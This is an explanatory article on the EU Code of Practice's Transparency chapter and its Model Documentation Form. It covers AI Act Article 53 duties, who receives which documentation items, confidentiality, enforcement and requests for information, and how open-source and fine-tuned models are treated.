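# The Transparency Chapter and Model Documentation Form of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

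## What the AI Act requires of model providers and what the chapter commits them to do

The Transparency chapter is one of three chapters in the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (the Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to keeping a standard set of records about each general-purpose AI model they release and to sharing parts of those records with regulators and with businesses that build on the model. The chapter includes a template for these records, the Model Documentation Form (the Form). Signing is voluntary, but the chapter helps companies meet binding duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024.

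Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model is a component of such products. The Act defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different systems. Large language models are the usual example. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

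General-purpose AI models have their own rules because thousands of products may be built on a single one. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has legal duties for that tool, which are hard to meet if it knows nothing about the model. The European Commission says this is why providers should ensure a good understanding of their models along the whole value chain. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system on the market has usually placed the model on the market too. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these providers.

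### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53(1) puts four duties on providers of general-purpose models. In the consolidated text of July 2026, which the Commission's online service desk carries as the European Commission's *Article 53*, they are as follows:

- (a) draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office and the national authorities on request;
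- (b) do the same with a set of information for downstream providers, the businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- (d) publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

The Transparency chapter covers only (a) and (b), and Article 53(2) exempts many open-source models from both. Copyright policy has its own chapter in the Code. The AI Office supplies a separate template for the public training summary. Providers use it to give an overview of their data, list the main collections and explain their other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The summary's intended users include copyright holders.

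Two annexes set the minimum content of the documentation. Annex XI, Section 1, lists what authorities may receive. The first part is a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, means of distribution, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence. The second part describes how the provider made the model, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used for training, and the energy consumed, which may be an estimate. The annex applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives a small developer some room to write less.

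Annex XII, which covers information for downstream providers, repeats most of the general description and adds practical matters such as the largest input the model accepts. SpringLex's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* also lists how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. The annex covers training data in less detail and omits compute, energy and the rationale for design choices. The requirements differ because Article 53(1)(b) is meant to help downstream providers understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations, whereas an authority may have to check how the provider built the model.

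A second section of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models must add detailed descriptions of their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and the system architecture, according to the German consultancy DATUREX's copy of the law. The Code covers this material in its Safety and Security chapter, under Measure 10.1. Article 53(1)(a) mentions evaluation results for every model, but the annex spells them out only for models with systemic risk, which leaves the requirement for other models unclear.

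### The Code's legal standing

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice, and Article 53(4) lets providers rely on one to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is available. Complying with such a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats the provider as compliant on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms this in recital 41, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and as granting no presumption of conformity.

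The Omnibus also rewrote Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and so give it general validity across the Union. Instead, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitors how well the code achieves its aims, and publishes its assessment of the code's adequacy. Little changes in practice for signatories, because the Commission had already found the Code adequate and recital 41 confirms that they may go on relying on it.

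A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under the AI Act as one that does. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signing mainly gives a provider a known standard for demonstrating compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods.

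Independent experts wrote the Code, with input from companies, academics and civil society. Each chapter has its own authors. Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS Alicante research foundation in Spain, and Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, wrote the Transparency chapter. The third draft, in March 2025, was the first to include the Form.

### The three measures

The chapter has one commitment, to document the model, which it divides into three measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the English text.

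**Measure 1.1** commits signatories to document at least everything the Form lists by the time they place a model on the market. Using the Form itself is optional, so a company can keep its own documentation system if it covers every item. The signatory updates the records when relevant facts change, including when it releases a new version of the same model, and keeps the superseded records until ten years after the model came onto the market. A provider that released a model in January 2027 and revised the documentation that September would have to keep the January version until January 2037.

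**Measure 1.2** commits signatories to publish contact details, normally on their websites, through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request documentation. When the AI Office makes a request, the signatory supplies the latest version by the deadline set in the request. Downstream providers receive the part of the documentation meant for them. They may also ask further questions, which the signatory answers within 14 days, "save for exceptional circumstances", if they need the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act.

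That last provision is probably the chapter's most useful addition for downstream businesses, because Article 53 requires providers to make information available to them but sets no deadline for answering questions. However, the chapter does not define exceptional circumstances, and a provider can withhold an answer to protect trade secrets or because it considers the information unnecessary. The measure only encourages signatories to consider whether they could make some or all of the documentation public.

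Under **Measure 1.3**, signatories check their records for quality and integrity, keep them as evidence of compliance, and protect them against unintended alteration. The chapter encourages them to use established protocols and technical standards for this but doesn't name any.

### How a request for documentation works

Downstream providers are entitled to their part of the documentation from the start, while authorities receive theirs only on request. Under the Code, that request always comes from the AI Office. This is in line with Article 88, which gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models, although Article 53(1)(a) on its own might suggest that national authorities can ask a model provider directly.

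Suppose a national authority is investigating a tool for ranking job applicants that one company built on another's model. Such tools are high-risk AI systems, the category of products that must meet the Act's heaviest requirements. If the authority cannot finish because it lacks information about the model, despite making all appropriate efforts to get it, Article 75(3) allows the authority to send a reasoned request to the AI Office.

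Under Article 91, the AI Office may then open a structured dialogue with the model's provider before making a formal request for information. In the request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. Under Article 75(3), the AI Office must give the national authority, within 30 days, any information the Office considers relevant to the system's compliance.

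The AI Office can also start the process itself to check whether the model provider is meeting its own duties. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement, can prompt a request if it shows that one is needed.

According to the chapter's introductory note, the AI Office will request only those items from the Form that are "strictly necessary" for the task at hand. Commitment 1, however, applies that test only to requests made on behalf of national authorities, and Measure 1.2 refers only to "necessary" information. Article 91 of the Act is broader still, because it lets the Commission request the documentation drawn up under Article 53 and applies a test of necessity only to additional information. A voluntary code can hardly narrow a power that the legislature gave the Commission, so the strict wording is best read as a description of how the AI Office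 intends to behave. A provider that wanted to resist a broad request would probably do better to rely on the general EU principle of proportionality.

The Digital Omnibus left Articles 53, 75(3) and 91 and both annexes unchanged, but national authorities will probably need them later than they would have before. High-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, now come under the rules on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until these dates, a national authority has few high-risk requirements to enforce and so little occasion to use Article 75(3), though it can still seek the Commission's help more generally under Article 88(2). The AI Office's own powers over models do not depend on this timetable, as *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually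 Have?* pointed out in Lawfare while the Omnibus was still under negotiation.

Member states may welcome the extra time. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing for that figure.

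Two other amendments affect who will use the route. The AI Office now has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. Previously it had this competence only where the same provider had developed both. National authorities will therefore need the AI Office's help mainly where the model and the system come from unrelated companies. In those cases, the revised Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the system's provider needs to comply. The original provision did not list AI models among the supplies that require such an agreement. Once the high-risk rules apply, this agreement could matter more than the Form to some downstream businesses, since they can negotiate it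 around their own product.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code. They include most of the large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI) and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other twelve are ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

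xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission notes that xAI will therefore have to show by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers whose models are in wide use, are also absent from the list. None of these companies has escaped Article 53 by staying away, although the exemption for open-source models may relieve some of them of the documentation duties for particular models.

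### Enforcement and the first requests

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3), which the Omnibus did not change. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum fine for the largest developers is billions of euros.

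A fine would come late in any enforcement case. For the most advanced models, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission's procedural rules, adopted in July 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, add further stages. They allow the Commission to request information before it opens formal proceedings and require it to give a provider at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings.

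The AI Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". The heading may mislead, because recipients need not answer a "simple request" under the Omnibus's new rules on AI systems. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, so if the letters were based on that article, the recipients had to reply.

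Commission spokesmen have confirmed the requests. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and respect for copyright (AFP, in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), so the requests are weak evidence of how the AI Office will enforce the documentation duties in particular. Mätzler reads them as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready, which is plausible, but he writes as an adviser to the companies concerned.

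On 31 July 2026 the Commission published a complaint form for downstream providers (businesses that build on a general-purpose model) that believe the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify as downstream providers and give reasons for the complaint, preferably with supporting documents. The Commission handles complaints confidentially. If a complaint has led to formal proceedings, the July procedural rules require the Commission to hear the complainant before closing the proceedings without a decision against the provider.

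The complaint channel supports the 14-day limit in Measure 1.2 only indirectly, because a complaint must allege a breach of the Act and the limit appears only in the Code. A business still waiting on day 15 would have to argue that the provider's silence amounts to a failure to make information available under Article 53(1)(b). If the provider has signed the Code, the business could also cite its commitment to the limit, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

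## What the Model Documentation Form records, who may see it and what stays confidential

The Form is an appendix to the Transparency chapter, and the European Commission also offers it as a fillable Word file. Its items fall into eight groups: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, the training process, data, computing power, and energy. Each item has three boxes, one each for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and a cross marks each intended recipient. A provider therefore keeps one document and gives each recipient a different extract.

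Fifteen items need a written description and have a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on its training. A provider that kept to these lengths would write about 3,000 words in all, and roughly 1,100 of them would go to downstream providers. Most of the other items are names, dates, links, tick-boxes and numbers.

### The items and their recipients

The table shows who receives the main items.

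| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of provider and model, release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture, types of input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications of the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Size band | Size band |
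| Channels through which the model is available in the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Channels open to downstream providers | No | No | Yes |
| Link to the licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of licence | No | No | Yes |
| Other assets released, such as code or data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
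| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type, provenance and curation of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, scope of data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks for unsuitable data and for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size of the datasets | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days and hardware days | Range in months | No |
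| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Compute for a sample task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

The general information identifies the model and the versions the document covers. Authorities also receive evidence that the model is authentic. For a downloadable model, this could be a secure hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's files. The code changes if anyone alters the files. For a model that runs only on the provider's servers, the web address of the service is enough.

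The Form has separate wording on distribution and licences for authorities and for downstream providers. Authorities learn how the model is already available in the EU and how much access each channel gives, such as whether users can download the model or only send it queries. Downstream providers learn how they can obtain the model. They receive only the type of licence, although the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists "the licence for the model". The difference probably matters little, because a downstream provider normally has to accept the licence before using the model.

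In the form, providers can describe either the uses they intend or the uses they restrict. They have the same choice for the types of AI system that can include the model. A company building a hiring tool might therefore learn that the provider does not prohibit using the model for recruitment, but not whether the provider considers it suitable for that purpose.

Under the Form, only downstream providers receive the technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools. The Form is narrower than the law on this point, because *Annex XI* also includes this item in the documentation for authorities. The AI Office can still get it through a request for additional information under Measure 1.2.

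The training items cover the main stages and methods of training, what the model was optimised for, and the reasons for the provider's choices. The Form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains on examples of human preferences.

All three recipients see which of six data sources the provider used: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data, or data collected by other means. They also receive a description of how the provider cleaned and processed the data. Only authorities learn how the provider selected the data, what subjects, regions and languages it covers, and, if the public training summary does not already explain it, how the provider acquired rights to third-party data.

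Authorities also receive descriptions of any checks for illegal content, unlawful use of personal data, and bias. The Form does not require these checks. It qualifies the descriptions with the words "if any", so a provider that made no checks can tell the authorities so and still complete the Form.

### How precision falls with the recipient

The level of detail given for parameters, dataset size, training time and training compute depends on who is reading. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), from March 2025, already had a size band for parameters but no coarser option for the other three quantities, so the reduced figures for national authorities were a late addition. They are probably meant to protect developers commercially, since these numbers together reveal a good deal about how a developer spent its training budget.

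An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a language model has 7.3×10^10 parameters (73 billion) and its developer trained it on 1.5×10^13 tokens (15 trillion), the words and word fragments that such models process. A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six go into making a prediction and four into adjusting the model afterwards:

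6 × (7.3×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) ≈ 6.6×10^24 operations

The rule gives the same result as an example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5×10^22 operations.

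Suppose also that the developer used 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Training would take about 76 days, or 1.9×10^5 chip-days. The recipients would then read:

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3×10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5×10^13 | 2×10^13 | Nothing |
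| Training compute | 6.6×10^24 | 10^24 | Nothing |
| Training time | 76 days, 1.9×10^5 H100 days | 1–3 months | Nothing |

Rounding to one significant figure turns 15 trillion tokens into 20 trillion, which overstates the dataset by a third. One significant figure is only the minimum precision, so the provider could give national authorities a more exact number.

The compute entry depends on how the provider interprets "order of magnitude", and the Form has no rule for this. Dropping the leading digits gives 10^24, which matches the style of the Form's own example. Rounding to the nearest power of ten gives 10^25, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, even though this model's compute is about a third below it. The ambiguity should do little harm, because the AI Office supervises these models and has the more precise figure.

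Downstream providers can estimate a minimum for the model's training compute, which they are not given. The template for the public training summary has three size bands for text, and this model would fall in the highest, above 10 trillion tokens. Combining that with the lower end of the parameter band gives a minimum of about 3×10^24 operations. The estimate works only for models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the Form records only the total number of parameters.

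### Energy figures and the "N/A" option

National authorities receive the figure for training energy at the same precision as the AI Office, in megawatt-hours to two significant figures. If each chip in the example drew 700 watts, training would use about 3,200 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. A national authority that knew the type of chip could use this figure to estimate compute much more closely than to a power of ten, so the coarser compute figure protects less than it appears to.

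A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the amount because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information. It must then disclose what type of information it lacks. This mainly affects developers that rent chips from a cloud company and cannot see how much electricity the data centre uses.

Few providers should need the "N/A" option. Annex XI and the Form both allow an estimate of energy use based on the computing resources used, and signatories already have to record hardware days for the AI Office. A developer that knows which chips it used, and for how long, can make the same calculation as above and add an allowance for cooling. The "N/A" option does not apply to training compute.

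The energy used to run a finished model depends on the operator's hardware and software, so the Form instead records the amount of computation needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, the invented model would need about 1.5×10^16 operations for that task.

The provider chooses the task, which makes figures from different companies hard to compare. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set common methods for measuring compute and energy through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Without one, providers describe their own methods.

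### What downstream providers do not receive

Downstream providers receive no information about the training process, the reasons for design choices, the checks for unsuitable data and bias, or energy use. The Form follows Annex XII in leaving these out, but Article 53(1)(b) also requires that the information be enough for downstream providers to understand the model and comply with the Act.

The two tests can diverge on the bias item. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of a hiring tool will have to manage risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. The model's provider may already have written 200 words on how it dealt with bias in the training data, but the Form reserves that description for authorities. The toolmaker would have to ask for it as additional information under Measure 1.2 and explain the need. The toolmaker has a reasonable case, although it would probably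 learn more about discrimination in hiring by testing its own product than from a short description of the training data.

Some relevant facts may still reach it. The description of data curation goes to all three recipients and covers filtering, so a provider that removed material to reduce bias might say so there. The Form's examples are more routine, such as removing advertisements and dividing text into tokens.

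### What the Form leaves out

The Form's most significant omission is evaluation results, which Article 53(1)(a) mentions for every model. The Form covers the data used for testing but has no item for how the provider tested the model, how well the model performed or what its known limitations are.

For models with systemic risk, the Code's Safety and Security chapter fills much of this gap. The March 2025 draft of the Form ended with items on these models' evaluations, adversarial testing, adaptations and system architecture. The final Form omits these items, which Measure 10.1 of that chapter covers instead.

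Under Commitment 7 of that chapter, signatories also prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before they place such a model on the market. They notify the AI Office of the report, so the Office learns about the model's assessment without having to ask. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, reproduces the commitment.

For other models, nothing in the Code requires a record of evaluation results, so a signatory could complete every item in the Form without keeping one. The Commission's finding that the Code is adequate suggests it would accept this, but according to the chapter, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A cautious provider would keep its test results with the Form. Most developers run such tests anyway, so this would add little work.

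The Form also doesn't require a list of individual datasets, although the AI Office can ask for more detail.

### Confidentiality

A model provider may withhold details from downstream providers to protect trade secrets, but Article 53(1)(a), which covers documentation for authorities, has no such exception. Instead, Article 53(7) requires recipients to treat whatever they obtain, "including trade secrets", in accordance with Article 78.

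Article 78 requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Exceptions from EU trade secrets law apply, for example for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Those bound by the article must also have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

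Article 78(2) also requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and exercising their powers. A provider facing a broad request could cite this limit as well as proportionality, though the Commission could reply that supervising models is one of its powers.

Under Article 78, confidentiality does not affect the rights and duties of EU and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate protection. The exact compute figures a developer gives to the AI Office may therefore reach other authorities, although each further recipient should be under a duty of confidentiality.

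It is less clear whether downstream providers must keep the information confidential. The March 2025 draft of the Form named them alongside authorities in its confidentiality notice, but the final notice names only the AI Office and national authorities. Measure 1.2 still makes disclosure to downstream providers subject to Articles 53(7) and 78. However, Article 78 applies to those "involved in the application" of the Act, and it is debatable whether that includes a business that merely builds on a model. A model provider that wants certainty should put confidentiality terms in its contract with the downstream provider.

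### What providers must publish

The Transparency chapter requires signatories to publish contact details but lets them decide whether to publish anything else. A signatory that considers releasing its documentation and decides against it has still kept its commitment. The Form has no column for journalists, researchers or the public, and the chapter gives them no right to request a copy.

The training summary is public. For models with systemic risk, signatories to the Safety and Security chapter also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary". Neither replaces the Form, since the training summary covers data and the safety summaries cover risk.

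A provider may still publish its own figures, because the confidentiality rules restrict only those who receive the information. The developer in the example could put its exact parameter count and training compute on its website, and downstream providers would then have the same two figures as the AI Office.

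## How open-source and modified models are treated

Many developers let anyone download their models. Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts these providers from the documentation duties if they meet three conditions:

- The model has a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it.
- The provider publishes the model's parameters, including the weights, along with information on its architecture and use. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.)
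- The model does not have systemic risk.

A provider that meets all three conditions does not have to provide documentation to authorities under Article 53(1)(a) or to downstream providers under Article 53(1)(b). The Transparency chapter's measures therefore do not apply to it either, as the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already specified. Such a provider based outside the EU also does not have to appoint an EU representative under Article 54.

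The copyright policy and the public training summary remain compulsory. An open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or compliance with copyright law, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so for now they largely determine who is exempt.

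The guidelines also require the information on use to cover at least the model's types of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. The Form covers most of this for downstream providers, but an exempt provider has to publish the model's limitations, which a signatory can leave out of the Form.

The exemption rests on the idea in recital 102 that open models of this kind are already highly transparent. The Commission does not consider openness sufficient to exempt models with systemic risk. People cannot tell from the weights which dangers the provider tested for or what it found, and the provider cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even when its training compute is below the threshold, so a provider could lose the exemption after release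 without changing its licence.

### Which licences qualify

Under the guidelines, a licence must grant all four rights without payment. The provider may verify users for safety or security reasons, ask for credit, and require people who redistribute the model to use the same or comparable terms. A licence does not qualify as open-source if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, demands a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or imposes extra terms above a certain number of users.

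Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, meets the licence requirement for the open-source exemption. It allows commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as the recipient keeps the required notices. OpenAI chose it for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), a study of how AI companies control the use of their models.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 and Llama 3 does not qualify for the open-source exemption. According to the same study, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need additional permission, which is almost exactly the guidelines' example of a disqualifying user limit. The exemption depends on the licence's terms and not on how many people they affect, so the limit disqualifies the licence even though very few companies will ever reach it. The licence also forbids using Llama to improve competing models,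 which is unrelated to safety. Meta therefore has to document any of these models that it keeps on the EU market, by August 2027 for those released before August 2025.

Licences that ban harmful uses are harder to judge. Under the guidelines, a licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on developing weapons would probably be allowed, but a ban on all medical uses might be too broad.

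### Charging for a model

A provider loses the exemption if it charges for access, use, modification or distribution, and the European Commission counts indirect forms of payment. For example, a provider loses it if the model is free for academics but not for companies, if users must buy a support contract, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website, where users have to pay or see paid advertising. Providers can still sell optional services, so a company can publish its weights under Apache 2.0 and sell a hosted version or premium tools alongside them. Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest category of business, do not count as charging.

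Personal data can also count as payment. If users must provide it to get the model, the provider keeps the exemption only if it uses the data strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain.

This rule could cause problems even for a public-interest project such as Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public universities. Users must give contact information to download Apertus 1.5, according to *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. Under a strict reading of the rule, the developers could not use that information even to tell users about updates. The Commission would be unwise to enforce the rule that strictly against a non-profit developer.

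### Fine-tuned and modified models

Businesses often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. In the Commission's view it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the guidelines compare the compute used for the modification with a threshold:

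| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training compute known or possible to estimate | One third of the original training compute |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 operations |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations |

The invented model from the previous section has 73 billion parameters and took 6.6×10^24 operations to train. A business that modified it would become a provider if the modification used more than 2.2×10^24 operations, equivalent to further training on about 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, already a large dataset for most companies, would use about one five-thousandth of that compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects the number to grow.

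The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to a large model but not extensive changes to a small one.

If the business could not learn or estimate the original compute, its threshold would fall to 3.3×10^22 operations, or about 76 billion tokens for this model. A provider's customers can therefore take on duties because the provider kept its compute secret. This is more likely because the Form does not require providers to share training compute with downstream providers, although downstream providers can often estimate it roughly.

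A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification. For example, under Recital 109 it can add information on the changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and training summary also cover only the data used for the modification. This is reasonable because a modifier rarely knows how the original developer made its choices.

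Documenting only the changes to a model leaves a gap when the original was exempt from technical documentation. A company could train an open model on another 5 trillion tokens and sell the result as a closed product. Its records would cover the further training, but the original model might have no technical documentation.

The rules are stricter when the original model has systemic risk. The modified model also counts as having systemic risk, so the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for that class. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

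Compute is a crude measure of how much a modification changes a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind instead. They would treat minor fine-tuning and system prompts as insubstantial, and training on human feedback and jailbreaking (removing or bypassing a model's safeguards) as substantial. Their approach would catch changes that use little compute but have serious effects, though somebody would have to decide where minor fine-tuning ends. The Commission's threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a drastic modification that used little compute as creating a new model, but the modifier would have little way of knowing this in advance.

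### The argument over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can point to two reasons in recital 102: open models contribute to research and economic growth, and their release already informs users. A business can test a model on its own task even if the model runs only on the provider's servers, but it needs the weights to examine the architecture or be sure it can keep using the same version.

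The exemption is also meant to relieve small developers. The Form is short, and few organisations can train a general-purpose model from scratch anyway, but answering questions could be a heavier burden. Without the exemption, a university laboratory might have to reply within 14 days, under Measure 1.2, to any number of businesses that had downloaded its model without its knowledge. Some researchers consider even the present relief too narrow. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that an open licence lifts only some of the duties from researchers who publish their models.

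Critics reply that published weights reveal little about how a developer made a model. Anyone can count the parameters, but they can't tell from the weights how much compute or energy the training used, or how the developer chose and cleaned the data. The Commission agrees about the data, which is why the training summary remains compulsory.

The critics' case is much stronger for authorities than for downstream businesses. Even when a model isn't exempt, the Form doesn't give those businesses information on compute, energy or the training process, so an exemption mainly removes the description of data curation and their right to ask questions. Being able to test the weights is probably more useful to most of them. Authorities lose the records of training, design choices, bias checks, compute and energy. The AI Office can still ask a provider to show that it qualifies for the exemption, but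 the provider may not have those records.

Compute is the most awkward omission, because it helps decide whether a model is exempt at all. A provider near the threshold has to estimate its compute to know whether it must notify the Commission, but it need not document the estimate if it is below 10^25 operations. Outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes enough information to estimate the compute themselves, as happened with the first Apertus model. *Apertus* (2025), its technical report, gives 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3×10^24 operations, a little under two thirds of the threshold.

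### What open developers publish in practice

Apertus goes well beyond what the exemption requires. Its developers released the first version in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, with the training code, intermediate versions of the model and scripts for reconstructing the data. The model's page, Swiss AI's *Apertus-70B-2509*, lists a Code of Practice document and transparency documentation for the AI Act under "Legal Aspects".

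The training summary is the part that the law does require. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, which came onto the EU market on 14 July 2026. Its entries include:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | 17 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages |
| Images | Between 1 million and 1 billion |
| Audio | Between 10,000 and 1 million hours |
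| Most recent pre-training data | 28 April 2026 |
| Data licensed commercially from rights holders | No |
| Data from users | No |
| Data from web crawlers | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Yes |
| Signatory to the Code | No |

The institute also names its large public datasets and explains how it handled opt-outs. If a website had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025, the developers removed its pages from all their earlier web data, back to 2013. The summary refers readers to the Code of Practice document for the copyright policy, but the link leads to the copy stored with the 2025 model. The space for an EU representative is blank, which is consistent with the exemption from Article 54.

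Even this summary is incomplete. The institute ticked "Yes" for crawlers but gave no details of how it used them, which is the main reason AIAL graded this summary well below the one for the first version.

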